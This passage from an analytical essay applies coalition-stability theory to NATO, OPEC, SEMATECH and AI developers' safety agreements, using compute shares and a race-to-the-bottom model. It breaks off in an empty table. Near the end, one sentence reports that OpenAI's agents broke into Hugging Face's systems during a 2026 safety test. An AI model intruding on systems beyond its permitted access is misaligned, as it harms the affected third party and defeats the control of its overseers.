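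It is unclear how much the threats achieved, because the United States could already operate bases in Greenland under a 1951 agreement with Denmark, which the new one amends, and it might have obtained much of what it gained by asking. The new agreement may reduce the danger to Denmark, since Washington now has less reason to want the territory itself. But other allies may have learned that threats against a member can produce concessions. Fakti's *Trump: We discussed the future of US troops in Europe in detail* reports that Trump said in November that his position had changed partly because "we got Greenland". If American goodwill depends on such concessions, a promise made after one concession may last only until the next demand.

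### American forces in Europe

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised allies in Brussels on 18 June 2026 and launched a six-month review of American forces in Europe, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth's Brussels broadside* (2026). About 80,000 American troops were in Europe by the autumn. Fakti's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* reports that officials had initially discussed withdrawing around 25,000, but that by late November allies expected a cut of about 5,000.

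Washington wanted European allies to take over most of the continent's conventional defence but also wanted to keep using its bases there for operations in the Middle East and elsewhere. It sent allies questionnaires about their defence investment and access to their bases and airspace. Several European countries had already restricted American aircraft's use of their bases. Washington's position is very close to Blankenship's dilemma, because allies that can defend themselves will find such requests easier to refuse.

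American officials also tried to reassure allies. In October the US ambassador to NATO sought to calm fears about the withdrawals, as Euronews' *‘We still love you’* (2026) reported. In November Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official leading the review, praised Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries for doing more, according to Gândul's *SUA amână prezentarea raportului privind reorganizarea prezenței militare americane din Europa*.

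If the United States rewarded effort consistently, allies could be more confident that spending more on defence would bring protection. The expected troop changes were mixed evidence that it did. Fakti reports that most of the departing troops would probably leave Germany, while Poland might receive more. This looks like a reward for effort, because Poland spends a much larger share of its GDP on defence than Germany does. But Colby had praised Germany too, and Poland's position near Russia would be a good reason to send troops there whatever it spent.

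### The November statement

Trump and NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte met in Florida on 25 November. Their joint statement urged Russia to avoid actions that might expand the war in Ukraine. Trump then posted his own version, which urged both Russia and Ukraine to avoid such actions. *Trump Adds Two Words That Change Meaning of NATO Statement* (King, 2026) quotes both versions. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported that a NATO official had told Politico that the version naming only Russia was the agreed text.

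The change broke no alliance commitment, since Ukraine is not a member and the statement was not a treaty. Trump also said he had talked at length at the meeting about wanting Russia to end its military aggression across Europe. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States would defend a NATO member. But it does show that the strongest member could change an agreed text on its own with little penalty. Rutte depended on American weapons for Ukraine and on Trump's support for NATO, so he had good reason not to object publicly.

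### What NATO decided in December

The United States did not present the results of its review when NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels on 2 December, the day after the original deadline. A week earlier, its deputy ambassador had told allies to expect the delay, according to Gândul. Infokava's *Rubio warns at NATO of rising risk the war will spread* cites reports that the results would come in 2027, though US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said they might come soon. European diplomats expected cuts of 5,000 to 10,000 troops, but Washington had made no final decision. Rutte announced no practical decisions after the meeting, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Rutte announces no practical decisions after meeting of NATO foreign ministers*, 2026).

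Officials and diplomats gave several explanations for the delay. Norway's foreign minister took it as a good sign, because talks with the Americans were going well. Others mentioned budgets or the risk of weakening the West's position in negotiations over Ukraine. A former NATO adviser, quoted in Gândul's *De ce Pentagonul pune frână retragerii trupelor americane din Europa?*, said American officers were trying to slow the cuts because they needed the European bases to supply forces off the coast of Iran. If that is right, the United States depends on its allies more than its threats to leave suggest.

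Ministers also had to deal with three Russian cruise missiles that had come down in Poland on 20 November. Poland asked its allies to shoot down such missiles while they were still over Ukraine. Rutte said there was no consensus for this. Other allies feared that it would draw them into a war with Russia. Norway's foreign minister said that NATO would defend all of its territory, but that there was broad agreement on staying out of the war.

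Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, any member that feels threatened can ask for consultations. Infokava reports that European countries were reluctant to do so despite Russian threats against Bulgaria, Romania and Poland, and that diplomats blamed uncertainty about American support. The European countries may have feared that a weak American response would make the doubts public and encourage Russia. An alliance can therefore look calm when its members avoid asking for consultations because they are afraid to test it.

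Trump later told Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, by telephone that the United States remained committed to collective defence, and repeated a promise of a permanent American base in Poland. But Polish officials had said that Poland was ready to fight if Russia attacked a Baltic state, without waiting for NATO to invoke Article 5. Poland's readiness to act first would make the Baltic states less dependent on Washington's decision. It could also draw the allies that most want to avoid a war with Russia into a war that Poland had already joined.

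## When a member gains by leaving

A member can leave a group openly rather than break a promise and hope that nobody can prove it, and in some groups it gains a lot by leaving. If the members have agreed to pump less oil or pollute less, one that leaves can pump or pollute more and still benefit from the restraint of those that stay.

In 1950, the economist George Stigler pointed out that a firm staying out of a merger sells at the same higher price as the merged firms without having to cut its own output. The promoter of a merger can therefore expect other firms to encourage the merger but not join it.

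### Internal and external stability

d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, showed why some cartels can keep their members anyway. In their model, some of the identical firms in an industry form a cartel and set the price that maximises their joint profit. The other firms sell as much as they like at that price. Cartel members have to restrict their output to keep the price up, so each earns less than each outsider.

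A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A firm that leaves a cartel of *k* members lowers the price, so it must compare its present profit with what an outsider earns when the cartel has only *k* − 1 members. If M(*k*) is a member's profit and F(*k*) an outsider's, internal stability requires F(*k* − 1) ≤ M(*k*), and external stability requires M(*k* + 1) ≤ F(*k*).

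The table applies their numerical example to an industry of five firms, scaled so that each firm earns 125 when there is no cartel.

| Firms in the cartel | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 125 |
| 1 | 126 | 128 |
| 2 | 130 | 136 |
| 3 | 137 | 151 |
| 4 | 149 | 177 |
| 5 | 167 | – |

If all five firms belong to the cartel, one of them can raise its profit from 167 to 177 by leaving. If four belong, a member still gains slightly by leaving, earning 151 instead of 149. But if three belong, a member that left would see its profit fall from 137 to 136, so it stays. Neither outsider gains by joining the three, because its profit would fall from 151 to 149.

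d’Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel of some size always exists when the number of firms is finite. Start with one firm and keep adding members as long as an outsider gains by joining. Nobody who gained by joining would gain by going back, so the process ends with a stable cartel. In their example it always has three members once the industry has at least four firms. With five firms in the industry, the cartel raises its members' profits by about 10%, but with ten firms the gain is only about 2%. A group can be stable and achieve very little.

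The definition assumes that the other members stay when one leaves. A farsighted firm in the five-firm cartel would realise that a second firm would leave after it and only three members would remain. The first firm to leave would then end up with 151, less than the 167 it started with. A cartel that fails the simple test may therefore survive if its members expect one departure to lead to another.

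### Treaties that nobody enforces

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no third party can enforce. In one model, a treaty's membership and terms are determined together, and in the other model, countries interact repeatedly. In both, a treaty does little better than no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

Suppose cutting pollution by *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, and each unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country. A country on its own cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gained. The *k* members of a treaty count the benefit to all of them, so each member cuts *k* units.

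If a member leaves, it cuts *k* − 1 fewer units. Each of the other *k* − 1 members also cuts one fewer unit, because they no longer count the leaver's benefit. The leaver therefore saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs and loses 2(*k* − 1) in benefits. In a treaty with three members, it saves 4 and loses 4, so it gains nothing by leaving. With four members it saves 7.5 and loses 6, and with ten it saves 49.5 and loses 18.

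Osmani and Tol point out that models of this kind can't explain the wide membership of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined it. The protocol provides two incentives to join that the simple model leaves out. It restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and since 1990 a fund financed by richer members has helped poorer ones to comply.

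Researchers also disagree about what the remaining members do after one leaves. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, discuss two concepts of stability. The cartel test assumes that the remaining members keep cooperating with each other. The alternative, which Chander and Tulkens developed in the 1990s, assumes that they stop, so a member that leaves has no agreement to free-ride on. This makes universal agreements much easier to sustain, provided members can compensate each other. But the remaining members may still gain from cooperating, which would make their threat to stop hard to believe.

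### An agreement to hold back

Suppose three members, A, B and C, hold 60, 20 and 20 units of productive capacity and consider leaving all of it idle. A member loses 1 for each of its own units it leaves idle. Each idle unit, whoever holds it, is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 each to B and C. No member will idle its units alone, since even A would lose 1 per unit to gain 0.5.

| | Units held | Benefit from 100 restrained units | Cost | Net |
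|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Together | 100 | 110 | 100 | +10 |

The agreement would benefit the group but not its strongest member. A will join only if B and C pay it at least 10 between them, and they can pay up to 20 without ending up worse off. If each pays 6.67, each of the three members gains 3.33 overall. The small members have to pay the large one because most of the losses from restraint fall on it, whereas in the Atlantis example the large member paid for defence and the small one benefited for free.

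If B left to keep its 20 units running and benefit from the others' restraint, A and C would give up the agreement, and B would get nothing. A and C together value each restrained unit at only 0.8, and it costs 1, so restraining their 80 units without B would bring them 64 in benefits at a cost of 80. B is therefore pivotal, and it stays as long as its payment to A leaves it with some gain. A and C are pivotal for the same reason.

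A pivotal member is also harder to satisfy. Each of the three can point out that the others will lose everything without it, and so demand most of the joint gain of 10. If two of them do this, the negotiations may fail even though a deal would benefit everyone.

Now a fourth member, D, joins the example, holding 2 units and valuing each restrained unit at 0.05. Inside the agreement, D receives 5.1 from the 102 restrained units and loses 2 by restraining its own, so it nets 3.1. If it leaves, the other three still gain from continuing, and D receives 5 without restraining anything. It therefore gains 1.9 by leaving. The others could offer D enough to stay, because its 2 units of restraint are worth 2.2 to them, but the joint gain would be only 0.3. They may reasonably decide that this isn't worth negotiating over.

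Whether a member is pivotal depends on the agreement's surplus as well as the member's size. B can't gain by leaving because the agreement produces only a small surplus. If restraint were worth more to A, the others could carry on without B, and B would then gain by leaving.

Suppose A values each restrained unit at 0.8 instead of 0.5. A and C together then value it at 1.1, so they would continue the agreement if B left. B would receive 24 from their 80 restrained units without restraining any of its own, compared with a net 10 inside the agreement. C would also gain by leaving if B stayed.

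| | A values a unit at 0.5 | A values a unit at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint net gain if all three stay | 10 | 40 |
| What A gets if it alone leaves | 0 | 0 |
| What B gets if it alone leaves | 0 | 24 |
| What C gets if it alone leaves | 0 | 24 |
| Total needed to keep all three | 0 | 48 |

Payments between members can hold a group together only if its joint gain at least equals the sum of what each member could get by leaving on its own. In the second case, the group has 40 to distribute and needs 48, so no division of the gains will keep everyone. An agreement between A and one of the small members is stable, so making restraint more valuable has reduced the agreement's coverage from 100 units to 80.

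### What payments can buy

Side payments don't help much when all members are alike, because a member that pays another to join then has less reason to stay. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed in 1993 that payments among identical countries can't enlarge a stable coalition unless some countries first commit to staying in it.

Payments are more useful among unequal members, because countries that suffer badly from pollution can gain by paying those that can cut it cheaply. Cristina Fuentes-Albero and Santiago Rubio, in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (2010), examined treaties between two types of country and found that inequality made little difference without payments. When countries differed in how much pollution harmed them, payments could enlarge a treaty, and the effect grew with the inequality. Matthew McGinty (2007) simulated 20 unequal countries and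 also found that treaties with payments could achieve much more than models with identical countries suggest.

This doesn't mean inequality is generally good for cooperation, because the models assume that members know each other's costs and that those who promise payments make them. A large polluter that could be paid to stop has a reason to exaggerate what stopping would cost, or even to pollute more before negotiations begin.

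Large groups may also do better by leaving small members out. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that negotiating climate agreements with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help. Even if these negotiations produced two or three competing treaties, emissions would fall. Many small emitters are in D's position, since the others can proceed without them. But leaving them out could be a mistake if pollution-intensive industries then moved to their territory.

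### Cartels with unequal members

A cartel member can also cheat without leaving. Olivier Compte, Frédéric Jenny and Patrick Rey modeled this in *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (2002), with firms that sell the same product but have unequal capacities.

Suppose customers want 100 units at the cartel's price, and three firms with capacities of 72, 24 and 24 divide sales in proportion to capacity, selling 60, 20 and 20. If the largest firm undercuts the others slightly, it can sell all 72 of its units for one period. The other two may retaliate by selling all they can make, but they can make only 48 units, so customers still have to buy the other 52 from the largest firm. That firm gains 12 units of sales once and loses 8 in every later period. By the repeated-game condition, it keeps the agreement only if δ, the weight it gives to the next period, is at least 12/20, or 0.6.

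If all three firms had a capacity of 40, each would need a δ of only 0.33. In both cases the threshold equals the largest firm's share of total capacity. Inequality makes this cartel more fragile because the small firms can't punish the large one effectively. If they had enough capacity to supply all 100 customers, they could take all of its sales, and inequality would matter much less.

When an oil-producing country sells more, it lowers the world price, including the price of the oil it was already selling. Suppose an extra million barrels a day would reduce the price from $80 to $72. If a country that sells 10 million barrels a day added the extra million, its daily revenue would fall from $800 million to $792 million. If a country that sells 1 million did the same, its daily revenue would rise from $80 million to $144 million. In this setting, the largest producer has the least to gain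 from breaking an agreement to limit sales.

This helps explain why Saudi Arabia was willing for years to cut production by more than its share. Its output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 4 million in 1985, while other OPEC members often exceeded their quotas. It then raised production sharply, and in 1986 the oil price fell by more than half. A large member may tolerate free-riding for years, but not indefinitely if the others keep selling more.

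### Who has left OPEC

OPEC has 11 members, which CNN's *OPEC Fast Facts* (2026) lists as Algeria, Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. Changes in production require a unanimous vote, but each government controls its own wells. The reasons for the departures below come mainly from Kommersant's *Как страны выходили из ОПЕК* (2026).

| Country | Left | Main reason |
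|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 1992 | A $2 million annual fee and a dispute over quotas |
| Gabon | 1995 | The membership fee |
| Indonesia | 2009 | It no longer exported oil |
| Indonesia, after rejoining | 2016 | It objected to a production cut |
| Qatar | 2019 | It wanted to concentrate on natural gas |
| Ecuador, after rejoining | 2020 | Budget problems |
| Angola | 2024 | It wanted a higher quota |
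| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 2026 | Frustration with production caps |

Indonesia's second departure fits the theory most clearly. It was too small to have much effect on the price, so it could reject the cut and still benefit from the other members' cuts. Its first departure had a different cause. A country that imports oil loses from a high price, so Indonesia no longer shared the cartel's goal.

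Angola is a weaker example than it first appears. It wanted to produce 1.18 million barrels a day, and OPEC and its partners offered 1.11 million. At $75 a barrel, the difference was worth about $5 million a day. But Angola was already struggling to produce more than the quota from its ageing fields, and its output did not rise much after it left. The dispute may have been more about status, or about future production, than about oil Angola could sell immediately.

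OPEC's membership fee is a weak explanation for Gabon's departure. The Straits Times' *US pushed Venezuela, Iraq to consider leaving OPEC, sources say* (2026) reports that every member now pays about €2.8 million a year, whatever the size of its economy. Gabon, which rejoined in 2016, produces roughly 200,000 barrels a day, so it pays more than 40 times as much per barrel as Saudi Arabia, but that is still only about €0.04 a barrel. An equal fee can make a small member feel unfairly treated, but one this small would make Gabon leave only if membership was worth very little to it.

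The UAE is harder to fit into a theory in which small members leave and large ones stay. It announced its withdrawal from OPEC, effective 1 May 2026. Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the UAE had about 14% of OPEC's capacity. A producer that large can expect its own extra oil to lower the price.

But the UAE had invested heavily in capacity that its quota didn't allow it to use. A country held to 70% of its capacity can gain much more by leaving than one already producing at 95%. Wood Mackenzie also noted that the UAE needs a lower oil price to balance its budget than its peers do, so it can better withstand a price war. Both facts made leaving more attractive, though they don't explain the timing. War had disrupted exports through the Strait of Hormuz, and Wood Mackenzie expected the departure to have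 little effect on the market in 2026. Rising political tension with Saudi Arabia probably mattered too.

OPEC has carried on without the UAE, so the UAE was not pivotal, at least in the short run. Its departure still makes future cuts less attractive to the remaining members, because they now have to offset the output of another large outsider. The United States, the world's largest producer, already benefits from OPEC's restraint without taking part in it.

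Venezuela and Iraq, both founding members of OPEC, considered leaving in 2026 but stayed. According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration encouraged both to consider it and prevented Venezuela from paying its dues. Venezuela had little to gain by leaving because OPEC had exempted it from quotas after its production collapsed. It pumped about 1.2 million barrels a day in September and was unlikely to face a quota until it reached about 2 million. Bakr (2026) argues in *Leaving OPEC won’t give Venezuela its oil back* that Venezuela would have given up political leverage without significantly increasing production.

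US pressure partly shaped Venezuela's decision. Washington controlled the country's access to state funds, and the pressure eased only after Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman intervened, according to people familiar with the matter. Coalition models usually treat membership as each member's own choice, so they omit cases where a powerful outsider can change a member's incentive to stay. Venezuela will chair OPEC's Board of Governors in 2027, according to Últimas Noticias' *Venezuela asumirá la presidencia de la Junta de Gobernadores de la Opep*.

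Iraq's oil ministry persuaded the prime minister to stay in OPEC and consider asking for a higher quota instead. Such a request is more persuasive now that the UAE has left, because the other members have seen that a large producer may leave if its quota is too low. But if OPEC agrees, other members will want higher quotas too, and the group will lose some of the restraint on output that makes it useful.

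### SEMATECH

SEMATECH was a research consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in 1987, when Japanese competitors were rapidly gaining market share. Its members shared research on manufacturing methods, so the main danger was that companies would use the results but leave the research to others. The US Department of Defense paid about half of SEMATECH's annual budget of roughly $200 million.

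According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each company paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $500 million in sales therefore paid 1%, one with $3 billion paid 0.5%, and one with only $20 million would have had to pay 5%. Members also sent engineers to the consortium's site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months.

Executives at smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers. These companies might also have had little influence over the research if they had joined. But the minimum dues kept companies from joining for almost nothing and using research that the others had paid for.

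At first SEMATECH made its results partly exclusive. Equipment makers that developed a product with its help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could use the consortium's intellectual property for the first two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly. In late 1991 SEMATECH suspended the equipment rule and kept only the members' right to buy new equipment first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months. It also dropped the two-year rule on intellectual property.

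LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal from SEMATECH in January 1992, and Harris Corporation followed a year later. SEMATECH had started to spend much more on helping equipment makers and less on developing ways to make advanced chips. In 1991 about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers, compared with less than $30 million two years earlier. The timing of the withdrawals fits the theory, since outsiders could now get more of the benefit without paying. None of the three companies was pivotal, so they could expect the research to continue without them. But the companies themselves complained about SEMATECH's new direction.

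The dues formula explains these departures less well than it explains why small companies never joined. LSI Logic and Micron each had several hundred million dollars in sales, so the $1 million floor didn't affect them, though they paid a higher percentage of their sales than the largest members. If the research was of little use to them, even a modest fee would not have been worth paying.

*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) describes a study by John Horrigan that offers some support for the complaint about whose needs the consortium served. Horrigan examined how share prices responded when SEMATECH announced technical advances. The announcements had a strong positive effect on companies that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but little effect on specialised chipmakers such as LSI Logic, Micron and Intel. A company's line of business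 only partly explains whether it left, however, because Intel stayed. Intel reportedly believed that it had saved $200–300 million in return for annual investments of about $17 million.

### Did members save money?

Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of members and non-members among 71 companies between 1970 and 1993. They controlled for each company's usual level of research, its age and industry conditions each year. They estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year across the members in their sample.

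They considered two reasons for a company to belong. Members might use the consortium to commit each other to research that none would fund alone because competitors would benefit too, in which case their total research spending should rise. Or they might share research that they would otherwise duplicate, in which case it should fall. The estimate favours the second explanation. If dues were about 1% of sales, a fall in total spending equal to 1.4% of sales means that each dollar of dues replaced about $2.40 of a member's own research. Savings that large give a company a good reason to stay.

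The estimate is much less reliable than it looks. Flamm and Wang found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One coefficient should have been about −0.01 instead of −1.04. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's members, and a dozen of the other companies didn't produce semiconductors at all. When Flamm and Wang added more chip companies and extended the data to 1998, the results varied widely between versions of the analysis. They concluded, with strong reservations, that membership seemed to reduce research spending somewhat.

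They also objected to the interpretation, because shared research may make a company's own projects more profitable and so lead it to spend more. Two companies might each reject a project because the preliminary work costs too much, but both go ahead if they can split that cost. A change in total spending therefore can't show by itself why companies joined.

Better evidence comes from the end of federal funding in 1996, after which the remaining members contributed more than they had before. If the subsidy had held the group together, many of them would probably have left. The consortium also began to admit foreign companies, which it had refused to do in 1988. By the early 2000s it had 13 corporate members, five of them foreign, and together the 13 accounted for a much larger share of world chip sales than the founders had.

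The members that stayed in SEMATECH probably found shared research cheaper than working alone, which made the consortium easier to hold together than a cartel. A company that leaves a cartel can immediately sell more at a price the remaining members support, whereas a company that left SEMATECH had to do the research on its own or wait for the results to reach outsiders.

Intel and Samsung, both large members, left much later, in about 2015, and the State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute soon absorbed what remained of the consortium. Their departure mattered far more than Micron's because they paid a large part of the budget, and the smaller members had little reason to continue without them. The theory predicts that a pivotal member will stay if it would lose something valuable when the group collapses. By 2015 Intel and Samsung may have had little to lose. Both had bought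 shares in ASML in 2012 and agreed to help pay for its research, so they could support the development of the machines they needed without sharing control with a dozen other companies.

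## Agreements among AI companies with unequal compute

Intel and Samsung could leave SEMATECH without losing much, partly because they had their own factories and research staff. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the three American AI developers that use the most compute, but they own almost none of it. A developer's share of compute is therefore a poor guide to how easily it could leave its partners.

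### Who uses the compute, and who owns it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). Epoch, a research organisation, converts each company's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five | Main source |
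|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% | Mostly its own |

These five companies are much closer to equal than NATO's members are. OpenAI had only about 1.1 times as much compute as DeepMind, and the sum of squared shares is 0.22, barely above the 0.20 that five equal companies would have. The ranges for the top two overlap so much that DeepMind may have had the most. The list leaves out the leading Chinese labs. Epoch AI started with American companies because it knows that industry better (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

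Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned the equivalent of about five million H100s, nearly three times what OpenAI used. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with other uses, such as recommendation systems. If an agreement among developers collapsed, Google could shift more of this compute to DeepMind as its contracts with customers expired. Google would therefore be in a stronger position without an agreement than DeepMind's 26% share suggests.

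Anthropic rents compute mainly from Amazon and Google. Both have invested in it, so they profit if it does well, but Google also competes with it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI, a rival that was not an established supplier. The deal covers all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone provides a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and about half as much as SpaceXAI was using.

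SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could hurt Anthropic by refusing to renew Anthropic's lease, but it would lose rent that could be more than twice the $6.8 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may depend even more on Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, at about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40% of Anthropic's total.

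A company can also withdraw access to its models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, offered its users OpenAI's models. After SpaceX, a competitor of OpenAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it intended to end this access, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Eleven weeks' notice is probably enough to switch a code editor to other models, but Anthropic could hardly replace a data centre in that time. A developer that relies on a rival's chips may therefore hesitate to accuse that rival of breaking a safety agreement.

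Compute is also an imperfect measure of who is ahead. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model does programming tasks largely by itself, even though DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic.

### What a consortium could provide

Developers might cooperate to exchange information about threats, to set common standards, or to slow development together. Inequality matters differently for each.

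| | Who can be shut out | How contributions combine | Who probably loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat information | Non-members | Mostly best shot, since one good report can serve everyone | A company that reveals flaws in its own product |
| Common standards | Uncertified companies, if customers or governments require certification | Partly weakest link, since attackers can choose the least careful developer | Small developers, which spread the cost of testing over fewer sales |
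| Joint slowing | Nobody | Weakest link if one dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster | Disputed |

Agreements to exchange threat information are the easiest to sustain. Sharing a report takes few resources, and a member that never shares risks losing access to the others' reports. The largest developer will probably contribute most, because a company with a billion users sees more attacks than one with a million. This would let smaller members free-ride, but the burden on the largest developer would be small.

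Standards can have high fixed costs. Suppose testing a new model costs $20 million. That is 0.04% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but 10% of a smaller developer's $200 million budget. Such a cost can give the smaller developer a reason to stay out of an agreement even if it barely affects the largest members.

Agreements to slow development together have the worst incentives, because a developer that refuses can free-ride on the others' restraint and take their customers. The restraint example suggested that the strongest member would need compensation for holding back, but race models lead to a somewhat different conclusion.

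### A race in which safety costs time

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described the best-known model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

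If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

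Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5.

1. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it.
2. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower, so it cuts safety and overtakes.
3. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win. That is worth slightly less than 0.2, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
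4. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake, and 0.4 is the highest safety the leader can keep.

In general, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

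A large lead removes the pressure to cut safety, because the follower would have to take enormous risks to win. Extra teams can make the race more dangerous, partly because they tend to narrow the lead. If capabilities are spread at random over some range, the leader is ahead of the second team by a third of that range on average when two teams compete, and by a sixth when five do.

In the example, both teams would gain from agreeing to be completely safe. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then break the agreement and win by choosing a safety level just below 0.8, which would give it almost 0.8. The leader has no reason to break the agreement, since it wins anyway. To keep the follower in the agreement, the leader would have to offer it about 0.3, which is less than the 0.6 the leader gains from the agreement.

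In the repeated game and the restraint example, by contrast, the stronger member was harder to keep in the agreement. In the race model, a safe agreement lets the leader win, which is all it wants from the agreement. The leader would have much less incentive to stay in an agreement that required it to stop while others caught up.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A close follower that knows the size of the gap can work out how much safety it must give up to win. This complicates any agreement that relies on disclosure, though disclosure may still be worth the risk if it lets members verify each other's compliance.

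The model leaves out much of how real developers compete. They release many systems, and a company that causes a serious accident can lose customers before anyone has "won". Safety work can also make a product more useful. The model is therefore more informative about a contest for one decisive advantage than about ordinary competition for sales.

### Can the leader afford to slow down?

One argument for the leader slowing down first is that it can use some of its lead to work on safety and still stay ahead. This requires the lead to be longer than the pause. Epoch's figures suggest that OpenAI's lead in compute was short. If OpenAI's compute had stayed at its end-of-2025 level while its rivals' grew fourfold a year, DeepMind would have matched it in less than a month, Anthropic in about three months, Meta in about five and SpaceXAI in about nine.

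A six-month freeze by OpenAI alone would have erased its lead in compute over three rivals. If the top four had frozen together, SpaceXAI could have doubled its compute to about 1.23 million H100-equivalents. That would have put it ahead of Meta and slightly ahead of Anthropic, but well behind OpenAI and DeepMind. Companies in the middle may therefore care more than the leader about getting the smallest company to join.

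The opposing argument is that the leader has the most to give up. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving customers. If the split was the same in 2026, a one-month pause in research would affect about $2 billion of compute. OpenAI would still owe rent on the chips, but could use many of them to serve customers or study safety. Google could rent spare chips to other companies, although some might use them to catch up with DeepMind.

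Both arguments can be right, because the leader may have the most money at stake and still be the least likely to lose its position. Which matters more depends on how long the pause lasts and who else joins it. A leader that is three months ahead has little excuse not to pause for a few weeks, even alone. But none of the five had a large enough lead in compute at the end of 2025 to pause alone for a year.

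In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race model predicts much the same behaviour from a company that fears being overtaken.

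But if every developer adopted that rule, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this problem, but only if each developer could check what the others were doing. The rule's effect also depends on how a company measures its lead. Anthropic ranked third in compute at the end of 2025, yet it could be ahead in model quality.

Developers have sometimes paused without such an agreement. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026), in late November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet safety standards. These pauses are evidence of restraint, but they don't show what either company would give up for the benefit of others. During a safety test that year, OpenAI's agents had broken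 into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, and a company has its own reasons to hold back a model that might do the same.

### Four attempts at cooperation

| | Who takes part | Who does not | What they undertake | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
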